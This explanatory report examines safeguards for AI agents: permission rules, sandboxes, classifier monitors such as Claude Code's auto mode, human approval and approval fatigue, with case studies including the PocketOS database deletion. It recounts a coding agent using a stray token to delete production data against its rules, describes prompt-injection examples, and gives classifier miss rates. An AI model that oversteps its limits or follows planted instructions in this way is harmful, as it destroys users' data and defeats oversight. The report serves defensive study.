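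Amazon rejected the newspaper's account in a public reply. It blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. The event affected one service in one of AWS's 39 regions, and no customers contacted the company about it. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer had been using a role (a set of permissions) broader than expected.

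Afterwards, AWS added staff training and made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Stack pointed out that Amazon had not specified who counted as a peer, or whether the rule covered agents as well as people.

The two accounts differ in tone, but in both, an agent with an engineer's permissions disrupted a live service, and those permissions were too broad. Amazon has a point that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, which is a reason to put checks outside the model. If the agent did nothing unusual and the permissions were wrong, the remedies are a tighter permission rule and a second reviewer. Amazon chose to require the reviewer. Its statements don't explain why Kiro's default request for authorisation didn't prevent the deletion. The engineer may have switched the requests off or approved this one.

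The case fits the organisational explanations but doesn't confirm them. The adoption target looks like pressure for output, and an outage that staff could foresee after an earlier one looks like normalised deviance. But the public evidence doesn't show that the target led these engineers to skip anything, or that they had got used to leaving Kiro unattended. According to Amazon, someone had set up the permissions wrongly and nobody noticed, so nobody chose to go without a check. Mistakes like this are probably a common reason for missing checks.

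Repenning and Sterman warn that managers tend to blame the person nearest a fault when the process caused it. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, accuses Amazon of something similar, crediting AI when the work goes well and blaming humans when it breaks. Blaming "user error" makes the accusation plausible, but Amazon also changed the process, as Repenning and Sterman would advise. It is harder to answer Quinn's other objection, that peer review requires colleagues to do the reviewing and Amazon had been laying off employees by the thousands.

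### The dispute over Amazon's retail outages

In March 2026 a separate dispute began over Amazon's shopping website. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that the site had four high-severity incidents in a week, including a six-hour outage that kept shoppers from checking out. An internal document prepared for a meeting about the outages originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting.

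According to the newspaper, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, also wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune that no such requirement existed (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*).

Amazon responded at greater length in a public statement. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said that the meeting was a routine weekly review, that AWS was not involved in the incidents, and that the reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI were false. It added that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial assertions.

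Amazon tightened its checks, according to internal documents reported by several outlets. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes a 90-day programme covering about 335 of the most critical retail systems. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that engineers had to document each change to these systems and have two people review their work before making it. The reported rules depend on how critical the system is, not on whether an engineer used AI, so they are compatible with Amazon's denial of AI-specific approval rules, but the conflict over senior sign-off remains unresolved.

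Teams also skip existing checks in cases that have little to do with AI. NDTV reports that Amazon lost about 120,000 orders in an outage on 2 March, to which Amazon Q contributed, and 6.3 million in another on 5 March. According to Amazon's internal documents, the larger outage was caused by a production change that somebody had deployed without using the formal documentation and approval process.

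The reports don't explain why. An employee quoted in PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* described a rising workload and problems "just piling up". This resembles the later steps of the capability trap, but one anonymous complaint can't establish a cause. Treadwell called the new measures temporary and promised "more durable solutions" alongside them. In the companies that Repenning and Sterman studied, managers usually did not return to prevention after an emergency, so whether Amazon avoided that pattern depends on what it kept after the 90 days.

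### What 157 open-source projects contain

Cases like these come to light because something went wrong, and they all come from one very large company. In a broader study from September 2026, Dai and colleagues examined 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 stars on GitHub, and recorded the controls and tests they could find in the code and documentation.

Approval controls were common. Of the 148 projects whose agents could run privileged commands, 137 had some form of approval or authorisation, while 103 had sandboxing or other isolation. Testing was much less even:

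| Kind of test | Projects | Share of 157 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 137 | 87.3% |
| Security- or safety-oriented tests | 95 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or red-team-style exercises | 78 | 49.7% |
| Prompt-injection, jailbreak or other adversarial tests | 8 | 5.1% |

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in text the agent reads, such as the line in the kettle complaint asking for $1,000. Dai and colleagues found that 97.8% of the projects they considered exposed to prompt injection had no test for it.

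Developers' incentives would roughly predict this contrast between approvals and adversarial tests. A developer can add an approval prompt quickly, and after that the user does the reviewing. An adversarial test takes the developer's own time, and its benefit is that an attack fails. The study also found possible ways around approvals in 123 projects, where an action that is checked in the agent's interactive mode appeared to be reachable through another mode, such as an automatic one. Dai and colleagues say these cases need review and do not claim that they are confirmed vulnerabilities.

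The study counts visible artefacts at a single point in time, so it can't show why a check is missing. It can't distinguish a test that a team postponed from one that nobody thought of, or show that anyone removed a check. Developers may lack good methods for testing agents against attack, or may keep such tests private. Many open-source developers also work without the delivery targets that Amazon's engineers face, which suggests that targets can't be the whole explanation. The counts also don't measure how safe a project is, since users may accept every approval prompt and a project may resist attacks well without adversarial tests.

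### When postponing is reasonable

Teams sometimes have good reasons to skip a check. Suppose one of the shop's engineers spends a week on a prototype refund agent that works on invented orders, with a payment tool that only writes a line to a file. None of its refunds can cost the shop money, and the engineer can undo everything by deleting the folder. Building and tuning a classifier at this stage would probably waste effort, because nobody knows yet which requests the agent will handle or how it will fail. Cunningham's case for borrowing applies here, as long as the team adds the missing checks when they matter.

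When a production line serving an important customer stops, Repenning and Sterman expect the manager to get it running before sending anyone to a training course. They object when postponing training becomes routine after the emergency.

A prototype can become routine in the same way. It is exempt from checks because of how little the agent can reach, and that can change with one line in a configuration file, when somebody replaces the mock payment tool with the real one or connects the customer database. The reasons for postponing checks then no longer apply, even though the code may look the same. The prototype's clean record isn't evidence that the agent is safe with real tools, because an agent that could only write to a file couldn't have lost any money.

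## Automatic validation of outputs and actions

An agent with real tools can make hundreds of calls in one session, too many for a person to inspect carefully. Automatic checks can cover every call, but each kind catches only some mistakes and adds delay and false alarms.

### Fixed rules on one tool call

Suppose the shop's agent asks to refund $1,000 for a "damaged" item. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, describes a system that would intercept this request before the payment tool runs. Uchibeke founded the company that operates the system, so the results come from an interested party. The system would handle the refund roughly like this:

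1. It looks up the agent's credential and refuses the call if the credential has expired or doesn't cover refunds.
2. It validates the request against a schema. The amount must be a number, and the currency and reason code must be text.
3. It applies the refund rules, comparing the amount with the agent's limit, the currency with a list of supported ones, and the reason code with a list of permitted ones.
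4. It allows or denies the call and signs a record of the decision. A denial includes a reason, which the agent can explain to the customer.

If the checking service is down, the system denies every call unless its operator has configured it otherwise. This protects the money but also stops all refunds.

Uchibeke tested the system in a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. About 7% of the refusals were for malformed requests, which a schema check catches, but the permission rules mattered more. Under a permissive policy, 74.6% of 788 attempts succeeded, while none of 879 succeeded under the strictest policy. But the strictest policy gave the agent no permissions and a limit of $0, so it would have blocked legitimate transfers too. The contest shows that persuading the model doesn't change the permission rules, but not how many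 attacks would succeed against an agent with enough permissions to be useful.

A limit on each call also leaves the total uncapped. If the shop caps refunds at $500, a fraudster can ask for ten refunds of $400. To prevent this, the harness has to keep a running total for each customer or agent and update it before checking the next call. Otherwise, two simultaneous refunds could both pass. The version Uchibeke tested checked each call separately, and a draft of the next version adds running totals. A rate limit similarly keeps a running count of calls, so it can stop an agent stuck in a loop but not a single disastrous call.

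Fixed rules need little computing, but they add some delay. Uchibeke measured a median delay of 53 milliseconds per decision, not counting the network trip to the service. Applying the rules took about 15 of those milliseconds, and the rest was spent looking up the credential, signing the record and handling the connection. A version on the user's own machine was slower, at 174 milliseconds, because it had to start a separate program. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) puts a plain permission lookup in the microseconds, but estimates tens to hundreds of milliseconds for rules that depend on context, such as the user's task or the origin of a value in the request.

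A check that takes 53 milliseconds per call adds about 11 seconds to a task with 200 calls, which few users would notice in an hour's work. A check that takes 300 milliseconds adds a minute. Teams can save time by skipping the check on low-stakes calls or reusing earlier decisions, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that attackers can exploit both shortcuts.

A sandbox adds most of its delay at startup. Uchibeke puts startup time at 100–300 milliseconds and cites a sandbox for browser agents that slowed them by 7–15%. A sandbox protects the host machine, but it can't enforce business rules on the actions it allows. If an agent has a $100 limit and the sandbox permits connections to the payment service, the sandbox won't block a $500 charge.

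### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database with a single call. The next day its founder, Crane, published an account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

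The agent was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the disk storage attached to a server. This required an access token for Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane's team had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send one deletion request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service. Railway's system accepted the request and deleted the production volume and the backups attached to it, and the whole incident took nine seconds.

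On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Cursor's standing prompt forbade the agent from running destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user asked for them, and the project's own rules forbade guessing. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken, which Crane called a confession. The model wrote that explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. Nothing outside the model enforced either rule, and the git rule didn't literally cover deleting a volume through a hosting company's API.

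Three deterministic checks could have prevented the loss or made it easy to reverse. A schema check or a rate limit wouldn't have helped, because there was only one request and it was well formed.

Limited token permissions would have stopped the call. Abdelwahab, who gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token had access to everything in the account. Crane complained that Railway's tokens couldn't be narrowed at all, but Railway's *Public API* documentation describes project tokens that work in only one environment, so a token for staging could not have deleted the production volume. Crane still had a point, because a project token restricts only the environment, and PocketOS needed a token that could change domains but not delete storage. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice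 obvious.

Delayed deletion would have let PocketOS undo the call. Railway (2025) had introduced a 48-hour grace period for deleted volumes the previous August, but only for deletions made through the dashboard, the website where people manage their systems. Deletions made through the API were still immediate. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, reported deleting the wrong production volume with the same API call. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the grace period didn't apply. The customer called the deletion their own mistake, so the gap was dangerous even without an agent.

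Separate backups eventually saved the data. The backups that PocketOS managed belonged to the volume, and Crane quotes Railway's documentation as warning that wiping a volume deletes them. But Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. By 27 April it had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Good Morning America (2026) reported that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said Railway restored the data within 30 minutes once they were in contact. Because the data had survived, much of the harm came from the days when PocketOS couldn't access it.

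Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to volume deletions through the API, as Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) records. It also delayed the deletion of the backups themselves, and said it would revisit how customers choose a token's permissions. Token permissions have proved harder to fix. Railway later added access groups to control which colleagues can see a project, but these don't change what a workspace token can access.

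The delay also covers only the deletion of a whole volume. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer had erased data with a command inside the database, which left the volume in place. The customer asked for the kind of recovery PocketOS had received and was told that the two scenarios were very different. In May, Railway added point-in-time recovery for Postgres, which restores a database to an earlier state and so suits this kind of loss better.

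Since September, Railway has offered isolated virtual machines for coding agents on every plan (Railway, *Changelog #0308*, 2026). A sandbox like this could have kept the agent away from the file with the token. But customers can connect these machines to their private network and existing databases, and an agent could then damage the data from inside the sandbox.

### Rules that are hard to fix in code

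Crane's experience suggests moving safety rules out of the prompt and into enforced controls, but many rules are hard to move. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, examined 481 public CLAUDE.md files, which hold a developer's standing instructions for Claude Code. A model identified 870 security rules and judged whether Claude Code had a built-in control that could enforce each one without extra code, and two security practitioners checked a sample. Only about 4–16% of the rules had such a control, depending on how closely it had to fit the rule.

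One of the rules was "Do not run rails credentials", and a permission rule can block that exact command. Another was "Never commit secrets or tokens". Claude Code's built-in controls match commands and file paths, so they can't detect a password in the text of a commit. The developer would have to add a program that scans for secrets.

The search found about two-thirds of the security rules in the files, so the percentages apply only to the rules it found. They also don't mean that the other rules are unenforceable, since custom code could handle some of them. Others call for a model because they depend on judgement, such as whether a file is confidential or whether the user meant to delete something.

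### Models that judge other models' actions

A classifier check can take the conversation into account as well as the tool call. In the shop's case, a customer might complain that a kettle is the wrong colour while the agent enters "damaged" as the reason for the refund. A fixed rule would accept that code because it is on the permitted list, but a classifier could flag the mismatch with the complaint. The classifier could also get this wrong, or a cleverly written message could get past it. Uchibeke puts the delay at 50–200 milliseconds per call for lightweight screening models.

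A second model can judge whether the conditions for an action hold, instead of only looking for signs of danger. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), every tool that changes data starts out locked. The judge may unlock it only when the results of earlier tool calls confirm each condition in the policy, along with the user's consent where the policy requires it. For a refund on a kettle, the judge would need to see the order record and the delivery date, because the customer's claim that it arrived yesterday wouldn't be enough. The lock is deterministic, so the agent can't get past it with a persuasive argument, but the judge can still unlock the tool by mistake.

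General-purpose models can be poor judges of specialised material. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested five of them on screening biological designs, using stand-ins for toxins and harmless substances. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 1% of the hazards, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 38%, and DeepSeek-v4-flash caught 78% but also flagged 18% of the harmless items. These rates exclude cases a model declined to assess, and some models declined many. A shop's refund policy is far easier to judge than a toxin, but results this varied are a good reason to test a judge on its actual task before relying on it.

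### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an alternative to asking the user about each action. By November, interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design in unusual detail and reports the classifier's error rates.

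Many calls never reach the classifier. Fixed rules allow tools that only read or search, as well as edits to files inside the project, which the user can reverse through version control. The user's narrow permission rules still apply, but auto mode suspends broad ones, such as a rule allowing any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. The classifier checks the rest, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

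For each of these calls, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't argue the classifier into approving something. It removes the tool results because hostile instructions usually arrive in them. But if the user asks to cancel "my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't determine without those results whether the agent found that name in a search or made it up. A separate probe scans the tool results and warns the agent about text that looks like an attack.

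The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter answers with a single yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the call, the call runs. If it flags the call, the model considers the same material again, this time reasoning at length before it decides. The call is blocked only if both stages object. Anthropic measured the results on its employees' real tool calls, on real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions, and on synthetic attempts to leak data:

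| Measure | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, 52 real cases of overstepping | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage can only release calls that the filter has flagged, so it reduces false alarms but increases misses. On these figures, it released about 95% of the false alarms and about 11% of the real oversteps that the filter had caught. Many users would accept that tradeoff, because a check that stops one harmless call in twelve is very hard to work with. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

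In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's instructions to fix this, but every version it tried had drawbacks that outweighed the benefits.

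When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way, so a false alarm usually results in one retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If no user is present, it stops.

Anthropic limited the extra computing by having the fast filter produce a single token, the smallest unit of text a model handles. The reasoning stage receives nearly identical input, so it can reuse most of the filter's processing. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) described the overhead as a small number of extra tokens per call and announced in August that subscribers on most plans would no longer pay for it.

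That announcement also gives newer error rates. In a controlled study, auto mode blocked 89% of 1,053 dangerous commands, far more than human testers did. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples. Anthropic strengthened it in response, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Part of that test used attacks Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement didn't come only from memorising examples.

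In a prompt injection test commissioned by Anthropic, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against its models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average with auto mode's check switched off, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. The test provides stronger evidence for the value of automatic review in OpenAI's Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with automatic review. OpenAI released a new version of that review shortly before Anthropic published the figures.

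Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Why most alarms can be false

In the earlier refund example, one refund in 200 was harmful and nearly one flag in five was real. When harmful actions are rarer, the share is much lower. Suppose a company's agents make 1,000,000 tool calls, 100 of them harmful, and a classifier check has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 0.5%. It stops 90 of the harmful calls and about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The share of its flags that are real is then

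$$\frac{90}{90 + 5{,}000} \approx 1.8\%$$

Catching more of the harmful calls would barely raise the share of flagged calls that are harmful. A check that caught all 100 would raise it only to about 2%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.05% would raise it to about 15%.

The check is useful even though most of its flags are false alarms, because it still stops 90 harmful calls. The 5,000 false alarms may be tolerable if the agent responds to each one by trying another way, as in auto mode, but if a person has to investigate them all, the work will take weeks.

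False alarms also add up over a long task. If each harmless call has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a task of 200 calls is

$$1 - 0.995^{200} \approx 63\%$$

A check that correctly allows 99.5% of harmless calls will still interrupt most long tasks at least once if false alarms occur at random. In practice, false alarms may cluster around certain commands, so that some tasks run without interruption and others stop repeatedly.

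The simplest remedy is to send fewer calls to the classifier. If fixed rules can safely clear 180 of the 200 calls, the chance of an interruption falls to about 10%. Auto mode's fixed rules for reading files and editing the project reduce the number of classifier calls, which also saves time and computing.

### Combining a sandbox with a classifier

In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, published the day auto mode came out, Willison (2026) objected to relying on it for protection against prompt injection. A model's judgement is non-deterministic, so a command it blocks today might get through tomorrow. Willison wanted coding agents to run by default in a sandbox that uses fixed rules to restrict access to files and network connections. He also noted that auto mode's default settings let an agent install the software packages already listed in a project. On the morning of the release, attackers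 had compromised a widely used package called LiteLLM, and a project that didn't pin its packages to exact versions could have installed the compromised version.

Willison is right about boundaries that a team can state in advance. If an agent never needs to read a developer's password files, a sandbox can make them unreachable, and there is no reason to use a model to judge each attempt. In the PocketOS case, a similar rule could have prevented the agent from accessing the token.

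Useful agents often need access to things they could damage. Anthropic argues against relying on sandboxes alone because each new capability needs configuration, and anything that requires access to the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. An agent that manages cloud servers must be able to contact the cloud provider, and a sandbox that permits the connection won't detect that the agent is deleting the wrong server, though a classifier might. The two checks can work together, with the sandbox limiting what the agent can reach and the classifier checking what it does within those limits.

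How much a second check helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of harmful actions, and either one can block a call. An action gets through only if both miss it:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{A misses}) \times P(\text{B misses} \mid \text{A misses})$$

If the errors are independent, B misses 10% of the actions that A missed, and together they miss 1%. If B misses half of what A missed, together they miss 5%. If both fail on exactly the same actions, they still miss 10%, and the second check adds cost without catching anything more.

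Two model checks are likely to share some errors, especially if they come from the same developer and read the same text. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) notes that language-model evaluators can favour outputs like their own. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined in auto mode involved ambiguous signs of consent, which a second model reading the same conversation could easily misread too. Attackers make the problem worse because they can keep trying until something passes both checks. A spending limit or a sandbox doesn't depend on the conversation, so a misleading message can't affect it in the same way.

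A second check also adds false alarms. If each check stops 0.5% of harmless calls and their false alarms are independent, the chance that a 200-call task is interrupted rises from 63% to about 87%. Blocking an action only when both checks flag it would nearly eliminate the false alarms, but a harmful action would then get through if either check missed it. If their errors are independent, two checks that each miss 10% of harmful actions would together miss 19%.

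A team can measure the overlap by running both checks on the same harmful actions and counting the ones that both let through. The test needs many examples, because if the true combined miss rate were 1%, a set of 52 actions like Anthropic's would contain about half a miss on average.

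## Human approval steps

A person could be a useful second check, because people often know things that a classifier can't find in the conversation. For example, a support worker may remember that the same customer reported a broken kettle last spring. But asking a person takes time. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents waiting for people accounted for 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic.

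### What an approval has to achieve

The delay is worthwhile only if the person would refuse a harmful action. Suppose the refund agent wants to pay $400 for the $60 kettle, and a support worker has to approve the payment. If the prompt shows only an order number and an amount, nothing looks wrong. The worker also has to understand what the prompt shows, which is harder for a line of code than for a price. With sixty other refunds in the queue, the worker may not have time to read it. And a worker whose manager complains about slow refunds may not feel free to refuse.

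Many approval prompts don't show the relevant facts. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that most approval prompts in production display a raw command on a single line. Approving "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

That example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which covers 290 reports of agents harming users' files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched to approving everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files. Every report describes harm, so the collection can't show how often a prompt prevented it.

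### Approval fatigue

In Claude Code's manual mode, the user must approve most file edits, shell commands and network requests before they run, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. A long task can therefore produce dozens of approval requests, nearly all of them harmless. Users then pay less attention to each request, a problem known as approval fatigue.

By Anthropic's count, Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts in March 2026 and 97% in August. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. The same users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work, so they do push back on some requests. Many of those rejections were probably disagreements about how to do the task rather than responses to danger.

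Many users avoid at least some of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. Sixty-two percent had either used the mode that bypasses permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode.

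For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle agents' permission requests, then ran a survey in which 107 people answered the questions about permissions. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Respondents probably overstated their care, since few people like to admit carelessness. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

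Salerno and colleagues also warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. A tool that offers "always allow" after the tenth approval may be making a permanent rule out of a choice the user made only because they were tired.

Users who stop approving individual actions may still supervise the agent. In Anthropic's usage data from early 2026, reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to watching the agent and stepping in. That works when a long task goes wrong slowly, but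 the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, which was too fast for anyone to step in.

Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission* and found that the only alternative to answering many approval prompts was often an automatic reviewer that users had little or no control over.

### The irony of automation

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" that develops more slowly than fatigue, which can pass after a rest. The more a machine does, the less its operators practise the work and the less they know about the machine's current state. They are then least prepared for the main job they are there to do, which is to take over when the machine fails.

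Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this to agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". In the shop, their argument would be that support staff learned what a false claim looks like by deciding forty refunds a day. Once the agent decides and the staff only approve, they get less practice in weighing evidence and noticing oddities, and new staff never get that practice. But the shop still relies on its staff to catch the unusual refund that the agent gets wrong, which takes more skill than deciding the routine ones.

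They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains a model on people's approvals, and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. Those summaries make the next reviewer's job harder.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, most of them highly experienced, for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers found code harder to review when they hadn't written it. One who wanted to change a font size spent a good while working out how the agent's code set it. After each correction, developers felt they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed other parts too. When they didn't know a programming library or language, they tended to trust the agent. One had shipped a feature in Go, a language the developer hadn't known a month earlier.

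These interviews show that people know less about work they haven't done themselves, but not that their skills decline. The interviews date from July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Mitchell and colleagues draw much of their other evidence from older kinds of automation and from tasks such as writing essays with a chatbot. A decline in skill is plausible, but its size is unknown because nobody in these studies spent months following people who approve agents' actions to see whether they got worse at it.

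Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks a person to authorise steps in a plan that is already running. This is a good argument that reviewing an agent's steps is harder, though people do learn hard tasks. They recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI, which takes little enough effort to try without settling the question. The shop could have each support worker decide a few refunds a week from scratch.

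### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Planting a dangerous command among the permission prompts can separate careful reviewers from careless ones, which approval rates alone can't do. For a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but didn't know which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

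The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining counts follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
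| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the classifier could stop a command, together they would have stopped

$$\frac{937 + 6}{1{,}053} \approx 89.6\%$$

Using both the classifier and a person would therefore have raised the detection rate by about 0.6 percentage points over the classifier alone and by 76 points over a person alone. The 0.6-point gain would have required a person to answer every prompt.

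The counts also show that the testers and the classifier tended to make the same errors. If their errors had been independent, the testers would have refused 13.6% of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or about 16, but they refused only 6. People were therefore a poor backup for the classifier here.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, though Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor chose at random when to plant the command. If the timing wasn't random, testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Fatigue also can't be the whole explanation, because five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on.

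One likely reason is that they weren't working on their own projects and could reasonably assume that a bad command would do no real harm in an environment built for a study. An engineer whose own database was at risk would probably refuse more often.

The choice of commands may also have favoured the classifier, because the experiment used clearly dangerous commands, which a classifier can recognise. It didn't test actions that look ordinary to anyone who doesn't know the business, such as cancelling the wrong customer's order, where people have an advantage. Anthropic also published no false alarm rates for this experiment, so a tester who refused every prompt would have had a perfect score.

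Anthropic was also testing its own product, shortly before making it the default. Willison, who had criticised auto mode in March, now accepted that it was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

These weaknesses could explain much of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. To match the classifier, people with something at stake would have to refuse dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did.

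### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions, where users did have something at stake. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and only from accounts whose holders had agreed to share their data. A model gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for how severe the harm was and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database.

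Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual sessions also had a higher rate of such harm at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

This comparison can't show that manual approval caused the extra harm, because users chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode and checks each action by hand when a session involves live infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause severe harm, and will look worse even if the checking helps.

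The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag harmless auto mode sessions more readily than harmless manual ones, the auto mode percentage will be lower even if the two modes are equally safe. No person confirmed the model's grades. The figures are good evidence that manual approval lets serious harm through, but much weaker evidence that auto mode prevents more of it.

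### Whether better prompts help

The testers in Anthropic's experiment saw frequent prompts with little information. Two other experiments from 2026 suggest that people can do better than those testers did, although neither reproduces ordinary working conditions.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines requests that look harmless on their own. In one example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

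The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval screen. Each volunteer decided 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The same, with exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
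| Details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Compared with reviewers who saw the short description, those who saw the best screen approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests, but they took twice as long and refused slightly more of the harmless requests. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The benefit of organising that information around the consequence is less certain, because the difference between the last two screens could plausibly be zero after statistical adjustment.

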